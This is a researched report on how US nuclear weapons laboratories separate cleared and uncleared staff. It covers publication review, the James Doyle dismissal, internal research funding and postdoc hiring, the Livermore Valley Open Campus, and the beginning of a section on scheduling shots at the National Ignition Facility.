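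The uncleared physicist would have had the advantage in a university physics department. Publications show other scientists what a person can do, and a classified project could not go on a public résumé. Rosenthal's younger interviewees understood this, and one told her that leaving weapons work got harder with every year spent in it. Gusterson told MIT News that weapons scientists had "really mortgaged their careers to American national defense".

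Many Livermore scientists did not want a university career, with its lower pay, constant grant applications and struggle for tenure, and they expected less freedom in industry. The laboratory gave them steady funding and clever colleagues, and one of them called it "the ultimate toy shop". Their families benefited less. Wives told Gusterson that they felt like "science widows" in the weeks before a test, when their husbands worked up to eighty hours a week and could not explain what they were doing.

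A clearance also has some value in the job market. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's careers page currently lists weapons engineering jobs for people who already have an active clearance. A designer with no recent publications might struggle to get a professorship but have a good chance of a job at another weapons site. The remark that weapons work is hard to leave is probably truest of people who want to return to open science.

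In 2007, Los Alamos told visitors to wear their badges on laboratory property, even while exercising, but to take them off before entering a shop or any other place where the public might see them.

### Evidence from recent years

It is unclear whether staff still feel this way, because recent first-hand public accounts by the laboratories' postdocs, foreign scientists and other uncleared staff are hard to find. The laboratories' many published rules can show that they still separate people by clearance and citizenship, but not whether an uncleared physicist feels like a second-class colleague or whether academics still refuse to send papers to weapons scientists.

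One of Rosenthal's findings is out of date. She wrote that all regular staff and technicians at Los Alamos and Sandia had to get a Q clearance, but Los Alamos now has jobs that require no clearance. Under Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uncleared Personal Identity Verification (UPIV)*, Americans in these jobs who need access for more than 179 days go through a basic federal background investigation. If the result is unfavorable, they immediately lose their badge and computer access. They can appeal, and if that fails, they can try again after a year, provided they have a genuine job offer.

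In Rosenthal's time, new employees expected to be cleared within months, but staff can now remain uncleared for as long as they hold the job. This could make uncleared staff feel more normal, because some of their colleagues are also uncleared and aren't waiting for a clearance. It could also leave them permanently outside the most important work. Surveys of uncleared staff could help settle this, especially if they covered promotion and who gets invited to meetings.

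Clearance still affects how people are received at other laboratories. Employees with the federal credential can register online before traveling among eight nuclear weapons sites, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Badging*. Sandia does not count cleared Department of Energy colleagues as visitors when it issues badges. But it does not accept uncleared federal credentials, according to Sandia's *Requesting Access (Cleared or Uncleared) for a Visitor*. A cleared designer from Livermore can therefore use the same badge at Sandia, while an uncleared Livermore physicist has to arrange a visit.

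Gusterson's rite of passage doesn't apply to foreign staff, who can't get a clearance, however long they stay, unless they become US citizens. Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncleared Foreign Nationals* says that they play a vital role in the laboratory's success. It also requires them, even if they are permanent residents, to have an approved plan before they use Sandia's sites or non-public information, and the request must be submitted 5 to 60 days ahead. Only US citizens on the staff may submit one, so a foreign scientist who wants to bring in a foreign student has to ask an American colleague to file the request.

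## How papers and recruits pass between open and classified work

A physicist without a clearance can spend years at a weapons laboratory and never enter a limited area alone. Her results can still reach the weapons designers, and she may eventually become one of them. The laboratory reviews anything she or her cleared colleagues want to publish.

### Publication review

A Los Alamos scientist who writes a paper on how a metal deforms under pressure can't decide for herself that it is unclassified, because the subject is close to weapons work. Anyone who writes about a potentially classified subject, including students and subcontractors, must ask a derivative classifier to review the work, according to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018).

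The classifier is usually a senior scientist or engineer who has a Q clearance, knows the subject and has passed a test, which he must retake every two years. He compares the paper with government classification guides, which list topics and the classification of each. He may not declassify anything or impose a restriction that the guides don't support. Some guides are classified, so an uncleared author may have to accept an answer without seeing the reason for it.

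The classifier also has to consider what a reader could infer. Two unclassified facts can become classified when combined, and a large collection of harmless facts can be classified because it is so complete. A fact that is unclassified for one technology may be classified for another, so Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* tells staff to choose a classifier trained in the relevant technology.

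Templeton (2021), in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*, explains the procedure to staff at the Los Alamos classified library, who use the same online system as the laboratory's other authors:

1. The author uploads the finished paper, states its intended audience and names a classifier and a line manager, who must be two different people. She can suggest a deadline.
2. The classifier reviews the paper.
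3. The line manager reviews it.
4. The laboratory's Classification Office carries out its own review and assigns a release number.

Sandia's procedure in 2007 was similar, except that the manager reviewed the paper last. If a reviewer wanted a change, the author got an automatic email and had to agree to the change before the paper received its number, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide to Completing Sandia’s Review & Approval Online Form* (2007).

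Some papers can skip most of this review. Los Alamos has a list of subject areas that officials have approved in advance as unclassified. Under an older version of the rules, authors checked for themselves that a paper fell within one of these areas and that none of the listed exceptions applied, though the paper still needed a release number. An author writing about galaxies would have had little else to do, but our physicist would probably need the full review. She might also need a separate check for export-controlled data, which a classifier has no authority to make.

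Recent figures on how long review takes are hard to find. In slides from 2003, Sandia National Laboratories listed a cut in review time from 44 days to 10 as one benefit of an electronic system, but it is unclear whether Sandia had achieved this or only hoped to. Los Alamos National Laboratory published 2,157 peer-reviewed papers in fiscal 2025, according to its *FY25 Annual Progress Report*. That is about 40 a week, so even a modest delay per paper would add up to a lot of waiting.

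An author who disagrees with a classifier can start by discussing the decision with him, and the two can bring in another classifier or a subject expert. If that fails, the author can appeal to the Classification Office and then submit a formal written challenge, which goes through the federal field office and the National Nuclear Security Administration to the Department of Energy's Office of Classification. The author can also write to that office directly. Sinkula says that nobody may retaliate against the author for any of this.

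Classifiers can get into trouble for classifying a paper too high as well as too low, since both count as misclassification. If a classifier follows the procedure but misreads a vague guide, the Classification Office may overrule him but won't penalize him. The procedure also depends on signers having the authority to classify. The DOE Office of Inspector General looked into a claim that someone had signed as a classifier without that authority. Its report, *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (January 2022), made four recommendations to Los Alamos's federal overseers.

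### The James Doyle case

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years, mostly on ways to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals. He had a Q clearance and had trained as a classifier. In his spare time he wrote an article arguing that nuclear deterrence was a myth and that the United States would be safer if all countries gave up nuclear weapons. The laboratory's rules did not require him to submit private writing for review, but he submitted the article anyway, and the laboratory cleared it. The journal *Survival* published it online on February 1, 2013.

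The fullest account of what followed is the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014). Five days after Doyle's article appeared, his supervisor told him that senior managers wanted copies of everything he had published. Doyle eventually learned that someone at the House Armed Services Committee had asked for them. On February 7 the laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, called him to a meeting, where three classifiers said they had found nothing secret in the article. Gerth overruled them and declared the article classified.

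The article stayed online, and the journal's editor said that nobody at the laboratory tried to have it withdrawn. This fits a Department of Energy policy against commenting to uncleared people on whether published information is classified, since a request to withdraw the article would have revealed that it contained a secret. The laboratory did insist on deleting drafts from Doyle's home computer. He refused at first, and says that officials then threatened to dock a day's pay for each day he held out. The laboratory suspended his Q clearance for a month. It also withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs without formally revoking it, so he could not appeal.

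Los Alamos dismissed Doyle on July 8, 2014, the day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the National Nuclear Security Administration about the dispute. Doyle believed the laboratory had used classification to censor and then punish him. He said one manager had told him in 2010 that reviewers would check future articles for "message and political content", and another had asked him to balance the new article with arguments in favor of nuclear weapons.

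The laboratory blamed budget constraints for Doyle's dismissal and said it was part of a series of layoffs, according to Physics Today's *Ernest Moniz asked to intervene in firing* (2014). Scott Gibbs, a senior manager who retired in 2014, told the Center for Public Integrity that the complaints he heard were about classified information, not Doyle's opinions. One came from a scientist in the weapons program and another from the congressional committee's staff. Gibbs described the withdrawal of Doyle's intelligence access as routine.

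Several officials then reviewed parts of the dispute:

- An internal review in September 2013 found that Doyle had followed the rules in good faith and that the laboratory's policy on private writing was unclear. It also found that the people who thought the article was classified had acted in good faith, and it saw "no evidence of infringement of intellectual freedom".
- The Department of Energy's classification director ruled that Gerth's decision was reasonable. The State Department's classification office also concluded that the article contained classified information.
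- The Department of Energy rejected Doyle's whistleblower complaint in June 2014, on the grounds that a debatable classification decision was not a "substantial violation" of a law or rule.

In September 2014, Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, asked the Department of Energy's inspector general to investigate whether the article or its views had led to Doyle's dismissal (Physics Today, *Investigation launched to review Los Alamos scientist’s firing*, 2014). A department official wrote to Doyle's lawyer that the department's leaders would not tolerate dismissals over scholarly views, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior DOE Official Wants Probe Into Firing of Los Alamos Dissident*. It is unclear what the inspector general concluded. By October, Doyle was working with Nuclear Watch New Mexico (Jacobson, *N.M. Nuke Activist Group Hires Fired LANL Nonproliferation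 Expert*, 2014).

The classification ruling was probably defensible. Two government offices outside the laboratory agreed with it, and Gibbs said officials had long disagreed about whether the material should be secret. Nobody has publicly identified the passage that was ruled classified. A researcher at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, said the article's references to Israel's nuclear weapons could not be secret because the government had already declassified documents about those weapons.

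The dismissal is harder to judge. Its timing looks bad for the laboratory, but Doyle's former supervisor, who respected him, said that funding for his expertise had been hard to find for some years. Even if the layoffs were real, managers could have chosen Doyle because of the article.

The Doyle case showed authors that clearance before publication did not protect them afterward. According to the internal review, the laboratory had cleared another article that the Department of Energy later called classified. Officials then urged staff to submit any writing related to their work for review, even if they wrote it in their own time. That might catch mistakes earlier, but Doyle had already submitted his article voluntarily.

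### Making an open problem out of a secret one

A cleared scientist who wants help from uncleared colleagues can often give them an unclassified problem with the same physics or mathematics as the secret one. He might replace plutonium with cerium, which also changes volume abruptly under pressure, or a weapon part with a flat plate. He might also ask for a faster way to solve a class of equations and suggest testing it on published problems.

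In 2025, for example, Los Alamos researchers published computer simulations of water molecules breaking apart on the surface of plutonium metal. The water split easily at first, but its oxygen stuck to the surface and soon blocked further reactions. Water that keeps breaking down in experiments is therefore probably reacting with plutonium oxide, not bare metal. The research was part of a project on the corrosion of machined plutonium, which matters to Los Alamos because it makes warhead cores. A designer would want to know about a particular part, its finish and the gas around it. The simulations didn't include these details, but they still suggest that the designer should model the oxide.

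Engineers in one Sandia program need to know whether the digital controllers in nuclear weapons, satellites and hypersonic vehicles will behave as intended, even under attack. A list of the weak points in a real warhead's controller would be secret. Researchers on most of the program's projects therefore practice on SIDLOC, a system for identifying and locating spacecraft that has a public website, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

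One team, with help from an intern, modeled how SIDLOC functions over its lifetime and is now adding models of possible attackers. Another team is mapping the routes an attacker could take through SIDLOC's hardware and software and looking for fixes that block several routes. If the tools work on SIDLOC, cleared engineers can try them on a weapon without the tools' developers needing to see it.

A related project has gone further, and Sandia is already moving its method into software that supports the weapons program. The method ensures that what engineers have proved about each component still holds when they assemble the components into a larger system. On one real system, which Sandia does not name, an analysis that had run out of memory after eight hours could finish in a minute with the new method.

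Secrecy may not be the only reason for using SIDLOC, since a shared test case also lets several teams compare results. But SIDLOC is a good substitute for the real system because it is similar enough to be useful and because outsiders can learn how it works without learning anything about a weapon.

Los Alamos classifiers apply what Sinkula calls the "Keystone Principle", which forbids anyone to divide classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. So a designer can't split a secret calculation into innocent-looking tasks and hand them out, and any problem shared openly has to be different from the secret one.

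His choice of problem can also reveal classified information, as could a hint over lunch about a higher pressure. It would be safer for him to ask a colleague for measurements over a wide range of pressures, but she would then spend much of her time on data he doesn't need.

The substitute may also behave differently from the real thing, and only cleared staff can find out whether it does. An uncleared physicist who wants to know whether her results were useful has to get a clearance and a job that gives her a need to know.

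### From postdoc to staff

Many scientists start at the laboratories as postdocs, in temporary research posts that usually last two or three years. Much of their funding comes from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, an internal fund for projects that the laboratories choose themselves. The corrosion and SIDLOC projects both received money from it.

Each laboratory raises the money through a charge on the work it does for its sponsors, including the weapons program. The practice goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, which thought laboratories needed some freedom to choose their own research in order to keep good scientists. The Department of Energy formalized it in 1985 and gave the fund its present name in 1991. The department must agree to each project before work starts.

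The figures below are for fiscal 2025. The costs come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), and the Livermore postdoc figures from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview* (2026). A postdoc counts as supported if the fund paid for at least a tenth of their time. Livermore's totals are calculated from its published percentages. The total number of Livermore postdocs is higher than the 307 on the lab's fact sheet, perhaps because it includes every postdoc who worked there during the year.

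| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fund | $227 million | $177 million | $265 million |
| Fund as a share of laboratory costs | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| All postdocs | 701 | about 370 | 486 |
| Postdocs supported by the fund | 439 (63%) | 205 (55%) | 278 (57%) |
| Postdocs who joined the staff | 65 | about 63 | 36 |
| Of these, supported by the fund | 39 (60%) | 48 (76%) | 19 (53%) |

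At Los Alamos, the fund's best-known fellowships encourage postdocs to take up other work. The fund pays a Director's Postdoctoral Fellow's whole salary in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in any third year. The fellow has to make up the difference by working on a sponsor's program, which may be a weapons program. The laboratory says that this often leads to a long-term job. Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellows get full support for three years and have more freedom to follow their own ideas. If Los Alamos published how many fellows of each kind later joined the weapons program, it would be easier to tell whether reducing the support leads more of them to join.

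Cole Pruitt's career at Livermore shows how a researcher can move from open to classified work. He arrived as a postdoc in 2019 with a doctorate in chemistry and worked on models of the forces that protons and neutrons experience as they pass through an atomic nucleus. He also estimated the models' uncertainty, which helps astrophysicists predict how elements form when neutron stars merge. Weapons designers, like astrophysicists, need to predict nuclear reactions that are hard to measure. Pruitt is now on the staff of Livermore's Design Physics Division, which works on nuclear weapons. In 2025 he won a national award for his open research.

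Wei Jia Ong also joined Livermore's staff after a postdoc there, but in the Nuclear and Chemical Sciences Division. She won a 2025 prize for research on explosions on the surfaces of neutron stars. Livermore would count both as conversions, the laboratories' term for postdocs who take staff jobs.

None of the three laboratories reports how many of the postdocs it converts to staff go into weapons work, and some of them may never get a clearance. The table therefore shows how well the laboratories keep scientists, but gives only an upper limit on how many postdocs went into weapons work that year.

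The laboratories' reports on the fund do not include clearance times, which would matter a lot to a postdoc considering the move. The available figures, such as Rosenthal's six months for a Q, are more than 15 years old, and current waits could be quite different. A postdoc can do open research while she waits, but she usually can't start the process early because of the rule against requesting clearances in advance.

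### How much recruiting depends on open research

The laboratories argue that they need the fund to recruit and keep good scientists. They point out that it supports more than half of their postdocs, and that people who have worked on its projects go on to win most of the top scientific honors. At Los Alamos, 59 of the 64 scientists who became laboratory fellows in the last ten years had worked on such projects. But so many scientists have worked on them that this alone is weak evidence that the fund was responsible for the fellows' success.

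At Los Alamos, about 9 percent of postdocs supported by the fund joined the staff in fiscal 2025, compared with 10 percent of other postdocs. At Sandia, the figures were 7 percent and 8 percent. Supported postdocs had a clear advantage only at Livermore, where 23 percent joined the staff, compared with about 9 percent of the others. Even there, the fund may have supported the most promising people, whom the laboratory would have hired anyway.

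This comparison isn't conclusive, because postdocs without the fund's support may also have been doing open research with other money. But it suggests the fund itself has little effect on who stays at Los Alamos and Sandia.

The number of staff jobs probably matters more. Conversions fell from 85 in fiscal 2023 to 36 in fiscal 2025 at Sandia, and from 101 to 65 in the last year at Los Alamos. Over those periods, the number of postdocs rose at Sandia and fell only slightly at Los Alamos, and the share supported by the fund hardly fell at either. The laboratories had plenty of candidates doing open research but hired fewer of them.

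Most new staff were never postdocs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports about 8,800 full-time employees, about 70 percent of whom have been there for ten years or less. That implies at least 600 hires a year. An average of about 70 postdocs a year have converted to staff since fiscal 2021, so they make up perhaps a tenth of new staff. Postdocs must be a much larger share of new research physicists, who are the most likely to care about publishing, but engineers, technicians and administrators are mostly hired in other ways.

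The claim that the laboratories could not recruit without open research is therefore too strong, at least for the staff as a whole. It is more believable for the small group of scientists who could get good university jobs. Someone like Pruitt might have turned down a job at a weapons laboratory at 30 if it had meant giving up publishing from the first day. The claim would be easier to judge if the laboratories reported how many former postdocs were doing classified weapons work five years after joining the staff.

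### The cost to the weapons mission

The argument over the fund is about money as well as recruiting, because sponsors could spend that money on weapons. Livermore's fund cost $177 million in fiscal 2025, more than the laboratory's fiscal 2026 funding for the W87-1 warhead. Some of Sandia's projects, such as those on gut bacteria and algae, seem far removed from nuclear weapons, and a program manager whose warhead is behind schedule might reasonably ask why part of the budget goes to them.

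Congress limits what the laboratories may charge sponsors for this research and requires an annual report to judge how far it supports national security. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the laboratories reviewed their 2025 projects and found that each group of sponsors got back at least as much relevant research as it had paid for. This is weak reassurance, since the laboratories were judging themselves and could count one project toward several missions. Los Alamos acknowledges that the amounts it counts as relevant to each mission add up to far more than the fund.

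Canceling the fund would not free all of that money for new weapons work, because some of the projects already serve the weapons program. The Los Alamos deputy director for weapons helps choose one group of projects, which received $49 million in fiscal 2025. Another project uses artificial intelligence to design explosives that can withstand heat. The fund makes up 5 to 6 percent of the laboratories' costs but accounts for about 38 percent of the papers published by Los Alamos and Livermore and a third of Sandia's. Without the fund, scientists elsewhere would have much less of the laboratories' work to read and criticize.

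Open research also takes less of the weapons staff's time than one might expect from its budget. At Los Alamos, students and postdocs account for 57 percent of the hours charged to the fund, and junior scientists and engineers another 15 percent. Senior staff still have to supervise them, and a designer who spends a day a week doing so has less time for classified warhead work. But few of the students and postdocs could do that work instead, because most probably have no clearance.

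## The Livermore Valley Open Campus

Since 2011, Livermore and Sandia, which has a smaller site across the road, have kept part of their land there open for unclassified work with outsiders. Outside scientists can read the weapons laboratories' papers anywhere, but to work with the staff they have to meet them, which long meant going through the gates.

### Waiting weeks for a meeting

US citizens must arrange visits to Sandia's California site at least three days ahead, and foreign nationals four to six weeks ahead, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL/CA Badging Information*. Approval for a foreign visitor to Livermore's main site can take up to eight weeks, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL).

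These delays were awkward in the San Francisco Bay Area, where immigrants run many of the companies that might work with the laboratories. The local newspaper Pleasanton Weekly reported in 2024 that staff often met people in a coffee shop instead. It gave the example of a president of Ford, a German citizen who was much easier to meet outside the gates. He would have needed approval as a visitor to enter, rather than the security clearance the newspaper mentions.

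Researchers can have a first conversation in a coffee shop, but they can't run experiments there. It also isn't obviously safer than a laboratory meeting room, since anyone at the next table could overhear them.

Companies could work with the laboratories before there was an open campus. In 2008, for example, Livermore and 15 companies started Hyperion, a shared computer system for testing new products. The main difficulty was the time and trouble that each visit took.

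### The Combustion Research Facility

Sandia had dealt with the same problem decades earlier, for people who study engines and flames. In the early 1970s, Dan Hartley and Ron Hill, researchers at its California site, were using lasers to study turbulent gas flow, which mattered for the design of a weapon component. They bounced laser light back and forth through a gas and identified its molecules from the scattered light. The method also worked on flames. Engine designers had no such tool, and the oil crisis had made efficient engines a national priority.

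Sandia National Laboratories' *History* (2011) reports that Hartley and two colleagues proposed a combustion program to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1973, and that the money arrived in 1978. The Combustion Research Facility was in use by November 1980, and Sandia dedicated it on March 6, 1981, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *1980s*. At first, one large laser supplied light to about 20 laboratories. Sandia added 16 more laboratories in 1999, which brought the building to 75,000 square feet.

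The facility stood outside the fences and away from the areas where Sandia developed classified weapons. Researchers came from universities and from companies, including engine makers and, later, steel and glass makers. Sandia's staff worked with them on what they called pre-competitive research, which produced basic results that Sandia published and every company could use. The companies did their proprietary work in their own laboratories, as the facility's director explains in Sandia National Laboratories' *After 40 years, Sandia's Combustion Research Facility still driving toward the future*. The building therefore didn't have to hold weapons secrets or trade secrets.

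The engine companies took a while to see the value of this, according to Bob Carling, who did research there for 27 years. He now says that every modern vehicle on the road has benefited, which is a big claim from an insider, but other results are more specific. Sandia and the engine maker Cummins designed a diesel engine entirely by computer, which cut development time and cost by about 10 percent, and more than 200,000 Ram trucks now use it. In the late 1980s, researchers at the facility developed ion imaging, a way of tracking molecules in chemical reactions that hundreds of laboratories around the world now use.

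Combustion was easier to separate from weapons work than most other subjects at a weapons laboratory. The laser method came from the weapons program, but the researchers could apply it to a truck engine without discussing warheads, and a large civilian industry wanted the results.

### Moving the fence

In 2009 Tom D'Agostino, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and Steve Koonin, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, authorized a 110-acre campus where the two sites meet. The land runs from the National Ignition Facility on Livermore's side to the Combustion Research Facility on Sandia's, according to Livermore's research magazine (S&TR, 2011). The planners modeled the campus on industrial research parks and wanted what LLNL's 2011 handout *Livermore Valley Open Campus* calls "campus-like security".

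The laboratories made three changes between late 2009 and 2011:

- They turned part of the land into a general access area, which the public may enter.
- They gave the Combustion Research Facility a new entrance that was easier for visitors to reach. The building had always been outside the weapons fences, but getting to it had evidently been less simple than that suggests.
- Livermore set up an interim computing center, where companies could get help from its supercomputing experts. It opened on June 30, 2011, behind a credit union off Greenville Road, according to LLNL's *Media advisory*.

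Most of this was cheap compared with building new laboratories. Andrew McIlroy, the Sandia executive who pushed for the campus, described the idea as moving the "guards, guns and gates back".

A German engineer with a meeting on Livermore's half of the campus can now drive in from Greenville Road and go straight to it without a clearance or escort. According to LLNL's *Directions from your current location*, campus visitors don't have to check in at the main badge office, but they need a badge to cut through the main site. If the meeting leads to a project, he could come back for weeks or months, and his company might get office space on the campus.

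Sandia's half seems less open. A map from Sandia National Laboratories (2025) gives one set of directions for both the open campus and the visitor badge office, and the last step is getting a badge. If Sandia's usual notice periods apply to that badge, the engineer might still have to wait weeks to see the Combustion Research Facility.

The uncleared physicist from the earlier sections could meet him on the campus and show him her measurements. She could not show him the export-controlled details of her instrument, because export rules depend on his nationality, not on where they meet.

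The campus has some security advantages. Foreign visitors who stay on it don't come near the limited areas, and cleared staff don't spend the day escorting them. *The CREATE Project*, a set of Sandia National Laboratories slides on a proposed building project, also argued for moving unclassified work onto the campus to free scarce space in the limited area for weapons work, and for separating the different types of area more clearly.

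The drawback is that the laboratories know less about who is coming. Livermore's campus hosted more than 620 events or meetings in 2023 and issued 1,540 guest passes, about 280 of them (18 percent) to people who were not US citizens. A foreign intelligence officer trying to meet Livermore's staff would find it easier to attend one of these meetings than to get through an eight-week approval. But the officer could also meet them at a conference or in the coffee shop, so the added risk is probably small as long as people keep classified work off the campus.

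In its *Final Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2023), which covers plans for Livermore up to 2035, NNSA proposes gradually removing or relocating the fences around limited areas so that people can walk around the site more freely. The general access areas would also grow around the campus and along Vasco Road, on the other side of the site, as Livermore builds more collaborative projects at its edges.

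### What the laboratories planned and what they built

Flad Architects' early plan, *Livermore Valley Open Campus*, proposed 33 buildings and three parking structures, built over 30 years, with about 3 million square feet for up to 4,000 people. S&TR put the space at 2.5 million square feet for the same number of people. The laboratories also named three "anchor" programs and several smaller candidates.

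The table compares these planned programs with what followed. It draws on LLNL's November 2025 factsheet *A Destination for Excellence* and, for Sandia's current centers, on Sandia National Laboratories. Defense One's *Sandia opens new facility dedicated to cybersecurity research* (2012) reported the opening of the cybersecurity laboratory, and insideHPC's *LLNL Dedicates New Supercomputer Facility* (2016) reported the opening of the computer building. The matches are approximate because the later centers often have different purposes from the planned programs.

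| Program in the 2011 plans | What followed |
|---|---|
| Transportation energy (anchor) | The existing Combustion Research Facility, with an 8,000-square-foot computing building added in 2010 |
| High-performance computing (anchor) | The innovation center opened in 2011, with offices in a new building from 2021; an unclassified computer building beside the campus from 2016 |
| High-energy-density science and fusion (anchor) | No building on the factsheet |
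| Cybersecurity | Sandia's Cybersecurity Technologies Research Laboratory, opened in 2012 |
| Hydrogen materials | Sandia's Center for Infrastructure Research and Innovation, which works on hydrogen fueling |
| Biosecurity | Sandia's Biotech Collaboration Center; Livermore's bio-resilience laboratory is still in development |
| Antineutrino physics, microscopy, climate | No building on the factsheet |
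| Not in the plans | Livermore's Advanced Manufacturing Laboratory, opened in 2020 |

The Advanced Manufacturing Laboratory is the clearest success on Livermore's side. The $10 million facility has 14,000 square feet of industrial 3D printers and chemistry laboratories, according to Hacienda's *Livermore Open Campus Gives Competitive Edge to Tri-Valley Industry*. About eleven companies were arranging to work there in 2018, before it opened. By 2024 it had hosted more than 20 partnerships with companies and universities.

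Livermore's other new buildings are an office block, Building 642, and a conference annex, Building 643. Officials opened both on August 10, 2021 (Thomas 2021, *LLNL, NNSA and elected officials celebrate opening of Livermore Valley Open Campus*). Together they have 25,000 to 28,000 square feet, and they house the computing innovation center, the office that deals with industry, and researchers in biology, materials and manufacturing. Livermore had earlier sought outside investors for a separate building for the computing center (LLNL, *NNSA green-lights new open campus building*), but the center ended up sharing space in the new buildings.

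Much of the rest was temporary. The map in LLNL's *Directions to Livermore Valley Open Campus* (2023) shows six trailers, used as offices and conference rooms. NNSA planned to demolish all six in 2026, along with the building that houses the Discovery Center, a public science museum that Livermore had just updated and reopened. It is unclear whether the demolition has gone ahead. If it happens before Livermore builds new offices, the lab's half of the campus will shrink.

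Several replacements exist only on paper:

- **Collaboration center.** NNSA's 2023 plans include a four-story building of 111,000 square feet with about 350 offices. The factsheet lists a "collaboration center" as if it were already open, but this is probably a name for the existing meeting rooms, because the large building was not among the two that Livermore was designing in mid-2024.
- **Bio-resilience laboratory.** Livermore expects to invite bids around April 2027 for a building worth more than $20 million, according to SamSearch's *New Integrated Bio-Resilience Laboratory (IBRL) 656*, which republishes a federal procurement forecast.
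- **Prototyping Enclave.** This would help companies get from one working prototype to making thousands. In January 2026, LLNL (2026) still described it as something the campus "will" have.

In slides from the early 2010s, Livermore put the campus's total space at more than 150,000 square feet, which apparently covered both laboratories. Adding the manufacturing laboratory and the 2021 offices brings the total to somewhat under 200,000 square feet. The true total could differ somewhat, but halfway through the 30 years, the campus probably has less than a tenth of the space in the master plan.

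Cost is the most likely reason. At the manufacturing laboratory's price per square foot, the full plan would have cost around $2 billion, and Congress has to approve the money for large buildings. The architects had said that growth would depend on funding, so the plan is better read as the most the land could hold than as a commitment to build. Giving staff a place to meet foreigners without weeks of paperwork, which was the original aim, required only a new boundary and a few rooms.

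The campus's effect on the amount of collaboration is harder to determine because the guest and partnership figures all date from after it opened, and neither laboratory has published comparable earlier figures. Some of the companies would probably have come anyway, as Hyperion's 15 partners did.

### What separation may cost

A campus for outsiders is most useful to the weapons program if cleared staff also spend time there, but they could easily skip its talks. A warhead designer's office is inside a limited area, and Livermore's main site covers about a square mile. To hear a talk on the campus, the designer has to lock up his classified papers and cross the site, and once there he can't mention the problem that made him want to go.

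The published figures cover events, guests and partnerships, but not how many cleared employees attend or which programs they come from. About 60 employees a year take a week-long course on starting companies at a University of California center next to the campus's other buildings, but that figure doesn't show whether any of them are weapons designers. Livermore could find out with a short survey, or by asking people to state their program when they sign up for a talk.

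There is a little more evidence on whether ideas return to classified work. Sandia's slides on the CREATE project say that the laboratory developed technology for gas transfer systems, which supply gas to a warhead, partly through unclassified work with universities. This is an example of open research helping a weapon component, but the slides were written to argue for a new building and don't show that the work took place on the campus. LLNL's 2026 strategy says that projects for outside sponsors "spin back" new ideas into NNSA programs, but it describes the whole laboratory and gives no figures.

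Chris Spadaccini, who manages the Advanced Manufacturing Laboratory, also wants to bring in technology from industry, improve it and send it out again. The successes the laboratories talk about are mostly technologies that went out to industry. Seurat licensed technology from the National Ignition Facility and uses it for metal 3D printing. Vector Atomic worked at the manufacturing laboratory on an alternative to GPS, with the military as its first backer. That work may well help national security, but it isn't an example of a result reaching a warhead designer. Such examples might be classified, so their absence from newspapers and brochures is only weak evidence that there are none. Livermore says it tracks how well its research moves into its mission programs, and it could publish a total for the campus without naming any weapon.

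Separation could also weaken contact between colleagues. An uncleared physicist who used to run into a warhead designer in the cafeteria will see less of him if her group moves to the campus. She will find it much easier to invite a foreign collaborator, but the designer may never hear about a measurement he could have used.

On the other hand, she might be happier on the campus. Nobody discusses classified work there, so she would not be the only person in the room who needs an escort. Rich Rankin, who ran Livermore's industry office, said in 2018 that the campus helped attract new employees because they wanted "more unfettered interactions". Neither laboratory has published a survey on whether staff on the campus feel closer to their cleared colleagues or more distant from them, or whether they are more or less likely to move into weapons work later.

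NNSA's building plans could help or hinder this. Fewer fences would make it easier for uncleared staff to walk across the main site. But NNSA also wants to house about 1,100 people from the weapons program together in new offices and concentrate staff around a lake at the center of the site, while the open campus stays at the southeastern corner.

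## Lasers and supercomputers shared by open and classified users

Some equipment at the weapons laboratories costs too much to buy twice. At Livermore, weapons scientists and outside academics take turns using the same giant laser, and the main classified and unclassified supercomputers stand next to each other. At Los Alamos, open users had a new supercomputer called Venado for about a year, until the laboratory moved it to a classified network and installed an OpenAI model on it.

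### How the National Ignition Facility divides its time

In a fusion experiment at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams strike a small gold cylinder that holds a capsule of frozen hydrogen. The cylinder fills with x-rays, which crush the capsule until the hydrogen fuses. Other experiments squeeze or heat different materials. Most of a nuclear weapon's energy comes from matter under similarly extreme conditions, which only specially designed facilities can create in a laboratory, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

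The same conditions interest astrophysicists. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) lists the facility's open projects for the year, including work on the hot iron around black holes, the white dwarf star Sirius B, and how heavy elements form. Brunton, who directs the facility, also reports that a recent fusion shot helped certify that the W87-1 warhead could survive an attack.

Four programs share the laser's shots, or firings, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling*, part of the facility's user guide. One works on fusion, one on other physics for the nuclear stockpile, and one on national security problems outside the stockpile program. The fourth, Discovery Science, does basic research and is the main way academics get to use the laser.

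Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Individuals, Committees, and Programs* explains who decides what gets a shot:

1. Review panels judge the proposals. The Discovery Science panel looks at scientific merit, while the other panels ask whether the team is likely to meet its technical and program goals.
2. Livermore's director sends NNSA a yearly plan for using the facility.
3. The facility's user office gives each program blocks of time, which the program fills with experiments.
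4. A scheduling committee combines the requests, grouping shots that need similar instruments.
5. A second committee, with a member from each program, approves the schedule for the whole year.

After that, anyone who wants to change the schedule has to file a formal request. This gives open users some protection, since a warhead program that falls behind can't simply take their scheduled week.

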